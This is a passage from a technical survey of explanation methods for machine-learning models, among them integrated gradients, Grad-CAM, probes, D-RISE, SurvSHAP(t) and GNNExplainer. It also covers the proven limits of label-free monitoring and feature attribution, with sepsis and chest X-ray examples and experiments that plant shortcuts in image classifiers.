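The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, because summing the rates of change along a path gives the total change. Users can check the calculation this way, since a sum far from that difference means the software has used too few points along the path.

Suppose the two signs in the small sepsis model can take any value from 0 to 1. Along the line from a patient with neither sign to a patient with both, each sign equals α. The gradient for lactate is 0.20 + 0.20α, which averages 0.30, and the gradient for fever is 0.10 + 0.20α, which averages 0.20. These averages are the attributions. They add up to the full rise of 0.50 and match the Shapley values here, but the two methods can differ. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated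 gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

They also argued that their method is the only one that meets a small set of reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of conditions. As with Shapley values, the proofs leave the choice of baseline to the user.

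The choice of baseline is awkward for X-rays. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. If a pixel is already black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so it gets no credit however much it affects the network's output. Air looks black on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung appears partly as a dark area of air where there should be lung tissue. An explanation with a black baseline could therefore leave out much of the evidence for the diagnosis.

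### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network scans an image for patterns it has learned. For each pattern it produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the pattern appears in each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these maps into a heat map for one class, such as "nodule" (a small round growth). Each feature map k gets a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score yᶜ over the map's Z cells:

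αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heat map is then

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

where Aᵏ is the feature map and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a map for round shadows has a weight of 0.5 and a map for rib edges has a weight of −0.2. A cell with a round-shadow value of 4 and a rib-edge value of 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and lights up. A cell with only the rib edge gets −1.0, which becomes zero. The heat map therefore doesn't show evidence against the class.

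Grad-CAM needs one ordinary run of the network and part of a backward pass to compute gradients, so it is much faster than hiding patches of the image one by one. It also leaves the network unchanged. An earlier method, CAM, required developers to replace the network's last layers and retrain it, which raised classification error by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison.

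The heat map is coarse because the last feature maps in the tested networks were 14 by 14 cells. If an X-ray shows 35 cm of the chest, each cell is 2.5 cm across, wider than many nodules. Viewing software usually smooths the grid into a continuous picture, so the map looks more precise than it is.

### Probes

Pixel attributions can't explain everything about an X-ray model. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a model might learn to treat the use of one as a sign of serious illness. No single pixel represents the scanner type, but the network may represent it in its activations, the values its internal units take for each image.

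A probe is a small classifier that tries to read such a concept from the activations. Staff could take 1,000 X-rays, half of them from portable scanners, run the network on each one and record the activations h at one layer. They would then fit a simple model, usually a logistic regression:

P(portable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the probe correctly identifies the scanner for 95% of new X-rays, where guessing would get 50%, that layer contains information about the scanner.

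The probe does not show that the network uses this information to detect nodules. One way to test this is to remove the part of h along w and see whether the nodule scores change. Even then, the network may encode the scanner in another way that the probe missed, or the removal may damage related information. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the network must compute its answer from the named concepts.

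Dhar and colleagues class probing as a model-specific, global method that suits auditors. Its main practical advantage for a hospital is that labels for the concept being probed may be easy to get. For example, an X-ray file often includes the scanner type, while confirming a nodule may take months.

### Boxes, curves, graphs and sentences

Each of the methods above needs a single number or a named concept to work on. Many models produce more complicated outputs, and anyone designing an explanation method for them has to define what counts as a change in the output.

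An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a probability for each class and often an "objectness" score for whether it contains anything. When part of the image is hidden, the detector may return a different list, and it isn't obvious which new box to compare with the old one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains image classifiers by hiding random parts of an image and weighting each mask by the resulting class probability. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors, but that they mainly explain a box's class and can't explain its location.

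D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced, covers both. It works in four steps:

1. Make about 5,000 random masks, each of which hides roughly half the image.
2. Run the detector on every masked image and collect the boxes it proposes.
3. Score each proposed box for similarity to the box being explained, and keep the highest score for each mask.
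4. Add up the masks, weighted by these scores. Areas that were usually visible when a similar box appeared come out bright.

The similarity score is a product:

s = overlap × class similarity × objectness

Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity compares their lists of class probabilities. If a masked image produces a box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, the mask gets a weight of 0.50, the product of the three. A box in the wrong place or with the wrong class would score low.

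Survival models raise a question about time. They predict a curve S(t), the probability that a patient survives beyond time t, and a feature may matter more at one year than at one week. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, calculate a Shapley value for each feature at every time point, so that

S(t, x) = average S(t) + Σ φₜ(x, d)

where φₜ(x, d) is the contribution of feature d at time t for patient x. Suppose average survival is 90% at one month and 70% at one year, and one patient's predictions are 87% and 45%. The explanation might attribute −1 point at one month and −20 points at one year to a weak heartbeat, with other features accounting for the remaining −2 and −5. An earlier method, SurvLIME, gives each feature one number for the whole curve and would miss this change.

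Krzyziński and colleagues tested SurvSHAP(t) on artificial data in which one feature first helps survival and later harms it. For a random survival forest, which can learn this reversal, the feature's attribution changed sign over time in 95% of cases. It never changed sign for a Cox model, a standard statistical model that can't represent the reversal. But a feature that was pure noise also changed sign in 48% of the forest's explanations, so a change of sign is weak evidence of a reversal unless the attributions are large enough to matter.

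They also applied it to records of 299 heart-failure patients in Pakistan. In one example, the influence of ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) grew over time. They rank features by adding up the size of each contribution over time, ignoring its sign, so the ranking alone would not show if a feature's effect reversed. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) describes a different method with almost the same name, SurvSHAP, which explains groups of patients with similar predicted survival.

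Graph neural networks make predictions about things that are connected, such as bank accounts linked by payments. Each account repeatedly updates its internal description using those of its neighbours, so a fraud score can depend on accounts several steps away. A list of the account's own features would omit much of the reason for the score. *GNNExplainer* (2019) therefore defines an explanation as a small part of the graph, G_S, with a selection of the features, X_S, that together carry the most information about the prediction Y:

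maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the method looks for the subgraph that leaves the network's prediction least uncertain. Fifty payments have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, too many to test. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes how GNNExplainer instead gives every connection and feature a weight between 0 and 1. It improves the weights step by step using the network's gradients, with penalties that favour small explanations and weights close to 0 or 1. This search may find a good subgraph but miss the best one.

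A natural way to explain generated text is to show the source of each sentence. Suppose a language model reads 40 notes from a patient's chart and writes that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A designer first has to decide whether a source is a passage that supports the sentence or one that caused the model to write it. A doctor checking the summary wants supporting text, such as a note that records the allergy, while a developer investigating an error wants the cause, which might be a note about the patient's sister.

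One way to measure the influence of a note is to remove it and recalculate how likely the model is to write the same sentence:

influence = ln P(sentence | all notes) − ln P(sentence | all notes except one)

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the influence is about 3.0. But if two notes mention the allergy, removing either one may barely change the probability, so both seem unimportant. The method then has to remove notes in combinations, much as LIME and KernelSHAP do with features. It also works only if the vendor reveals the model's probabilities. If the model relied on something it learned in training, none of the 40 notes is the source, and tracing the source would require access to the training data. A citation the model writes is easier to get, but it is also generated text, and someone still has to check it.

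### One suspicious region, two explanations

Suppose a detector examines a chest X-ray and draws two boxes labelled "nodule". One surrounds a real lesion 2 cm across in the right lung, and the other surrounds healthy tissue in the left lung, beside an electrode stuck to the patient's chest. The boxes show where the model detected nodules, but not what it based those detections on.

A Grad-CAM heat map for the class "nodule" would probably highlight both places. Petsiuk and colleagues found this problem with YOLOv3, a common detector whose feature maps each hold several detections. Grad-CAM highlighted all the objects of a similar kind instead of only the one they had asked about. D-RISE would produce a separate map for each box. The map for the real lesion might be brightest on the lesion and the map for the false detection on the electrode, so the developer would know what to fix.

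The nearest medical example is *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), in which a model drew two boxes on a thyroid ultrasound image, only one of which contained a nodule. D-RISE was the only method tested that explained the correct and incorrect boxes separately. On ordinary photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues found that the brightest point of the D-RISE map lay inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. This shows that D-RISE points to the right object, but it is weaker evidence that the map shows what the model relied on, because a detector can rely on things outside the box, such as a tap when detecting a sink.

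Grad-CAM takes little enough compute to run on every X-ray. Each month, the hospital could record the average share of the heat that falls outside the lungs. If that share jumped from 10% to 30% after a new scanner arrived, the hospital would have reason to look for a marker or an artefact in the new images. But the average might not change if the model started to confuse electrodes with nodules, because electrodes often lie over the lungs. D-RISE could reveal that confusion by measuring how much of each detection's map falls inside that detection's box.

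D-RISE can also investigate lesions that the model missed. Once a radiologist finds one, staff can draw a box around it and use D-RISE to map which parts of the image would support that box. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, the map highlighted its straps. The model had evidently responded to the straps, so the failure probably came later, perhaps when it filtered its proposals. A map with nothing highlighted near the lesion would suggest that the model had never learned what such lesions look like. Gradient methods can't do this because they start from an output, and a missed object has none.

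D-RISE is slow, taking Petsiuk and colleagues 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector, Faster R-CNN. At that rate, 1,000 X-rays a month would take 19 to 47 hours on the graphics processor they used, though newer ones are faster. The hospital could reserve D-RISE for disputed boxes and a random sample. Neither method would show which features the model used within a bright region. A map centred on the lesion looks the same whether the model responded to the lesion's edge, density or shape.

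A method that fits a model's output may still be wrong for the user's purpose. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that the guarantees behind popular methods seldom relate to what people want to use them for, such as finding a spurious pattern. She recommends developing a method for one real use and testing it there. For the X-ray monitor, that would mean testing whether the maps change when the detector starts to fail.

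### What each choice costs

| Method | Access needed | Work per explanation | If the vendor replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | The trees | One pass through each tree, or one per reference patient | Works only if the new model consists of trees |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Works on most neural networks |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | One run and part of a backward pass | Works only on convolutional networks |
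| Probe | Activations | One run, after training the probe | Needs a new probe |
| D-RISE | Boxes and class probabilities | About 5,000 runs per image | Works on other detectors |
| SurvSHAP(t) | Survival curves | Many runs | Works on other survival models |
| GNNExplainer | Gradients | A separate search for each prediction | Works only on graph networks |

Access is the main obstacle for a hospital that buys its models. Dhar and colleagues note that model-specific methods require full access, which the vendor of a closed product may not give. The vendor could run the method itself and send the hospital the results, keeping its weights secret, but the hospital would then have to trust the vendor's calculation. Model-agnostic methods can also need more information than a product provides. D-RISE works best with all of a detector's proposed boxes and their class probabilities, but a commercial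 viewer may show only the final boxes.

The right choice also depends on how many explanations the hospital needs. Petsiuk and colleagues note that black-box methods save developers time because they work on many models, while faster white-box methods are better for large-scale or real-time use. A team that explains ten disputed X-rays a month therefore has little reason to build a method specific to its detector, unlike a team that explains every hourly sepsis score from a tree-based model.

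A hospital can lose the work it put into such a method when the model is replaced. If the vendor switches from boosted trees to a neural network, TreeSHAP stops working, and the hospital can no longer compare each new month's attributions with earlier ones. Even routine retraining can make a probe useless, because the same concept may end up in different activations. To keep a usable record, the hospital could run both the old and new models on the same patients for a few weeks and explain both. This requires the vendor to announce the replacement and keep the old version available.

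Comparisons between vendors have a similar problem. One vendor might use path-dependent TreeSHAP on the log-odds and report that lactate accounts for 30% of its sepsis score. Another might use integrated gradients on the probability, with a healthy patient as the baseline, and report 20%. The difference could come entirely from the methods. Galinkin notes that someone who has learned to read Shapley values can read them for any type of model, but the numbers are comparable only if both vendors calculated them in the same way. A hospital choosing between the two products could run KernelSHAP on both with its own reference patients, although the calculation is slower and adds sampling noise. The vendors could still use the model-specific methods to find faults.

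## What has been proved about monitoring without labels and about explanations

Better software can make explanations faster and less noisy, but it can't remove some mathematical limits on monitoring. The most basic limit applies to every monitor that works without labels, including those that use explanations.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the hospital's model flags 120 of 1,000 patients this month, as usual, and nobody yet knows who had sepsis. In one possible world, 30 patients have sepsis and the model has flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. In another, the patients, readings, scores and alerts are the same and 30 patients again have sepsis, but the model has flagged only 15 of them, a sensitivity of 50%. A monitor without labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it produces the same result, which is wrong in at least one of them. Adding randomness to the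 monitor doesn't help, because it would then raise an alarm equally often in each world.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this argument. They assume perfect knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the old data, pₛ(x, y), and of the distribution of inputs after deployment, pₜ(x), but no new labels. They show that this information determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier after deployment if and only if, together with any assumptions about the drift, it leaves only one possible distribution of outcomes given inputs, pₜ(y|x).

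If the available data allow only one pₜ(y|x), anyone can calculate a classifier's error from it. Conversely, suppose the data allow two that differ for some patients. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts "no sepsis" wherever the first gives the higher risk and "sepsis" wherever the first gives the lower risk. For 100 patients with a 30% risk under the first and a 10% risk under the second, this classifier would make, on average, 30 errors under the first and 10 under the second, although the available data are the same.

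The proof uses a classifier chosen to make it work. For a particular sepsis model, the differences between two worlds might cancel out and leave the accuracy unchanged, but the hospital would need labels to find out. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the inputs.

Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of drift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but patients with and without it look the same as before. Suppose the hospital's alerts double to 240 a month and the alert itself is the only input. Under covariate shift, one alert in five is still correct. Under label shift, the model still flags 80% of patients with sepsis and about 10% of the others, so 240 alerts means that about 201 patients have sepsis.

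| | Usual month | Alerts double, covariate shift | Alerts double, label shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct alerts | 24 | 48 | 161 |
| False alarms | 96 | 192 | 79 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 5 | 40 |

Alert counts alone can't show which shift has happened, as with Epic's sepsis model early in the pandemic, but staff can tell from a few labels. If they reviewed the charts of 20 flagged patients, they would expect to find about 4 with sepsis in the first case and 13 in the second.

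### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

If the hospital is willing to assume covariate shift, it can reweight its old labelled patients to resemble the new ones:

estimated error = average over old patients of [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] × (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right)

Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of patients under 70 and 15% of older patients, and the older group grows from 30% to 50% of admissions. Each older patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each younger one 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The estimated error rate rises from 10.1% to 11.5%. If the hospital opened a children's ward and its old data included no children, the formula would divide by zero.

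*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume p(y|x) stays the same. It examines what happens when the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time. A fault such as the analyser's change of units can break the assumption, because a recorded lactate of 9 no longer implies the same risk as before.

Another common assumption is that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have sepsis. If the risks of the flagged patients add up to 24 and those of everyone else to 6, the estimated sensitivity is 24/30, or 80%, without any labels. But the scores are the same in both of the worlds above, so the estimate would also be 80% in the world where the true sensitivity is 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution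 Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that nobody can establish calibration on new data without labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, which helps when one outcome is rare, but their method still needs the assumption.

Such estimates can still be good in practice. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold on old labelled data so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. On most of their standard benchmarks, the estimate was off by less than six percentage points on average. When the new images showed subtypes of objects that were missing from the training data, it was off by 7 to 18 points on average. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization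 for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence can stop tracking accuracy after a shift in the data, and that models can agree more with each other even while their predictions are consistently wrong.

Rosenfeld and Garg calculate an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The limit holds if the critic's disagreement with the model increases from old to new data by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement does. They report that this condition held in effectively all their experiments. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) presents the result as a limit for covariate shift. In the two-worlds example, the old and new inputs look alike, so no critic can agree with the model on one set and disagree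 on the other. The limit would stay near the old error rate even if the model missed many more patients.

### The same limit for explanations

Pure concept shift changes neither the model nor its inputs, so a month's attributions would be the same before and after it, apart from sampling noise. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a set of label-free measures, including changes in scores, uncertainty and disagreement between models, and found that pure concept shift changed none of them in any time window in either of the two domains tested. The result also covers a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves, for models that rank company shares, that no way of combining such a model's scores detects pure concept shift better than chance.

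In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose monitoring attributions for drift, but say that they "do not overcome" these limits. Their proof concerns how attributions relate to outputs. Because Shapley values add up to the score minus a fixed average, two patients with different scores must have different attributions, but two patients with the same score can also have different attributions. If lactate usually adds 0.20 to a score and temperature 0.10, and the amounts swap the following month, the score stays the same while the attributions change. Attributions can therefore reveal changes that an output monitor would miss. But an unchanged model's attributions can't shift unless its inputs do, so in principle an input monitor could detect the same changes. Attributions are more useful for showing which input changes affect the model.

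These results apply only when the model is unchanged and the concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs, so they don't cover the switch to routine lactate tests, which did leave one. The hospital could compare the old model's explanations with those of a new model trained on recent patients, but training the new model would require labels.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most popular feature attribution methods can fail to show what a model does, not only whether it is right.

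In this example, three models compute risk from lactate alone. The patient has a lactate of 4, and the reference patient has a lactate of 1.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (reference patient) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 (this patient) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Lactate's attribution | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

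Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute 0.30 to lactate in all three models, which is the whole difference between the two patients' scores. But a slightly higher lactate would raise this patient's score in model A, lower it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. A zero attribution doesn't show that lactate has no effect, either. If model A gave the reference patient a risk of 0.40, lactate's attribution would be zero, although the score would still rise with lactate near this patient. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

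Their main theorem has four conditions. The attribution method must be complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of curves, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. The reference data must include values outside the neighbourhood. Finally, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a few straight pieces outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

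Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible local behaviours satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives 50% for each, a total of 1. Both figures are worst cases over all the models that fit each behaviour. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model that uses one feature. That feature's attribution must equal the patient's score minus the average score over the reference data. They keep the model fixed near the patient and change it elsewhere to give that average any value they want. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any attribution.

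The questions affected are practical. An X-ray team might ask whether a model responds to a hospital's mark in the corner of the image. A refused loan applicant might ask whether to raise or lower some figure to improve the decision, which researchers call recourse. Both depend on a simpler question, whether the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers this simpler question correctly for small enough changes. In the table, the gradient would be positive for model A, negative for B and zero for C.

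*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. But each model in the table has at most one bend, and the proof needs only slightly more complicated models. *Sum-of-Parts* suggests attributing the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

### Knowing how complicated the model is

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly what a person can rule out about a model's other predictions on tabular data after seeing one prediction and its explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases.

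SHAP values are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each sampled patient in a tiny leaf of their own, so it can produce any predictions for them without affecting the SHAP values for the patient whose prediction is being explained. SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are likewise informative only if the recipient knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. A gradient accurately approximates the effect of a small enough change, but without such a limit the recipient can't tell how small the change must be. A counterfactual is informative even for a complicated model if it is the nearest case with a different decision, because every closer case must then have the original decision. Practical search tools do not guarantee that they find the nearest case.

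Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, including when a hospital averages a month of SHAP values. They consider only what a person can rule out with certainty, and leave open what many explanations might make probable. They also say that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data. For high-risk uses, they suggest supplying information about the model's complexity with each explanation, and a hospital could ask its vendor for this information.

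Suppose lactate and blood pressure carry much the same information, and retraining sometimes produces a model that relies more on one and sometimes more on the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that any ranking that always puts the same one first will be wrong about some of these models. The core proof is formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The only way to keep the ranking stable without such errors is to leave the two features tied, for example by averaging attributions over many retrained models. Practitioners at the European Central Bank described explanations changing after retraining, and some of those changes may therefore be unavoidable.

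### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason explanation methods disagree. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model g to the complicated model f around one case, and differ only in which altered copies of the case they use and how they measure the fit. The table pairs several of these methods with questions the hospital might ask.

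| Method | Altered copies | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Tiny changes to the readings | What would a very small change do? |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the readings | How does the score respond to measurement error? |
| Integrated gradients | Points between the baseline and the case | How does the score build up from a healthy patient's? |
| Occlusion | One reading removed at a time | What if one test were missing? |
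| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random combinations of readings removed | What if several tests were missing? |

The "no free lunch" theorem for explanations applies when a model f is explained by a model from a simple class G. However well the explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any model in G could achieve across all inputs. The proof works by finding an input where the explanation fits badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. If f is itself in G, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

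For example, in the small sepsis model from earlier, where lactate and fever interact, LIME with a very narrow width gives −0.10 + 0.40A + 0.30B for the patient with both signs. This equation matches the model exactly for that patient and for patients with only one sign, but it gives a patient with neither sign a risk of −0.10 instead of 0.10. Another linear equation could spread the error more evenly, but every linear equation is off by at least 0.05 for at least one of the four kinds of patient.

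Han and colleagues also tested the methods on data about life expectancy and home loans. They changed the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the model's output changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. Which method ranks highest therefore depends on the test a researcher chooses.

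Chaszczewicz found a similar problem in the literature on images, text and graphs. In each field, researchers first demonstrated a method in a simple setting, and later evaluations disagreed about whether it worked. Han and colleagues' theorem supports her case against all-purpose explainers, but it doesn't show that a method designed for one kind of output is better. D-RISE is designed for object detectors, but it hides random halves of an image, which may be the wrong test for someone who wants to know about a slight blur. Even when a method suits the output, users still have to decide which changes to the input matter.

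### Typical models and direct tests

These proofs describe the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like B. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which proves similar limits for pictures of what a network's units respond to, treats how often this happens as an open problem. Its counterexamples are simple enough for networks to learn, but calculating how often networks learn them would require solving major problems in learning theory.

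For less extreme cases, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time in a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets and tested attributions on questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests asked about single pixels, which few users care about, and none of the experiments used the boosted trees common in hospitals. The results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they don't show how often attributions would mislead the staff monitoring a sepsis model.

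A team that knows its question in advance can often skip the attribution. To find out whether a lactate of 4.5 would raise the patient's score, staff can enter 4.5 and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a broader version of this test, which asks whether any change of up to δ in one feature moves the output by at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a sensitive model with probability

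1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. A team that knows what the watermark looks like could instead remove it and run the model again.

Direct testing only works for questions that somebody thinks to ask. In the newsgroup example, the researchers would have had little reason to test the word "Posting" before LIME highlighted it. After that, they could delete it from a few hundred messages and count how many predictions changed.

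## Whether explanations expose a fault that was planted

LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but nobody knows whether it missed other faults, because there is no complete list of a real model's faults to check against. If a heat map for the hospital's X-ray model highlights a collarbone instead of the nodule, the map may be wrong about what the model uses, or the model may really be using the collarbone.

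Researchers plant faults in models because comparing an explanation with expert judgement doesn't show whether it describes the model correctly. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a benchmark in which seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. The methods' maps could have been wrong, or they could have correctly shown that the networks relied on the wrong parts of the images. Sarpong and Commey describe the same difficulty with text, where annotators can mark the words they consider evidence but can't know which words the model used. To plant a fault, researchers train a model to rely on a feature they have chosen and check that it does. They then see whether the explanation shows it.

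### Randomised weights and labels

The simplest fault to plant is to destroy what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this to image networks in two ways. One test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other shuffled the labels before training, so the network memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change greatly in both tests.

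Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail. Both methods' maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it neatly outlines the ribs and heart.

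The integrated gradients map for a picture of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values changed almost at once, and its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the image can show through whatever the network does. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

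Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that these results depend on the task as well as the method. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so maps from a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be correct. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, and both halves of the image for the untrained ones. Plain gradients did equally well.

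The reply covers only these two methods and the random-weights test, and it relies largely on example images. It doesn't dispute that a map should depend on the model. Its main lesson is that a method that fails on one task may still work on another, and that passing a test is little evidence of which method is better. A hospital can't rely on results from photographs of birds, but its vendor could run the random-weights test on the hospital's own X-rays in an afternoon. If the maps stayed the same with random weights, they would be useless for monitoring that model, whatever the reason.

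### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to that outcome. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a slight background blur. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto every training image of a child before puberty.

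They called a network faulty if adding the shortcut to an image from another class changed the network's answer to the class linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time. In sound networks, this happened less than 10% of the time. Because they knew the cause of each faulty answer, they also knew the ideal explanation, a map with all its weight on the tag. The table shows how similar the actual maps of tagged images were to the ideal one, where 1 means identical. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and above 0.75 is high.

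| Method | Hand: faulty | Hand: sound | Knee: faulty | Knee: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in faulty networks, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, did best. But the maps also highlighted the tag in sound networks that ignored it, and for the dog photographs there was almost no difference between faulty and sound networks. The methods probably highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network uses it. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to test the network with the tag removed, but not to conclude that the network is faulty. None of the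 methods reliably showed that faulty networks depended on the blur, which has no edges to highlight.

These results assume that the engineer knows what to look for. To simulate one who doesn't, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from faulty and sound networks. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They concluded that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. The evidence is convincing for guided backpropagation but less so for the other methods, whose maps were only weakly similar by their own rule of thumb. Even so, an engineer with a single network would have no sound copy to compare it with, and two sound networks trained separately might differ as much as a faulty one and a sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from networks with and without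 planted shortcuts, suggests, however, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

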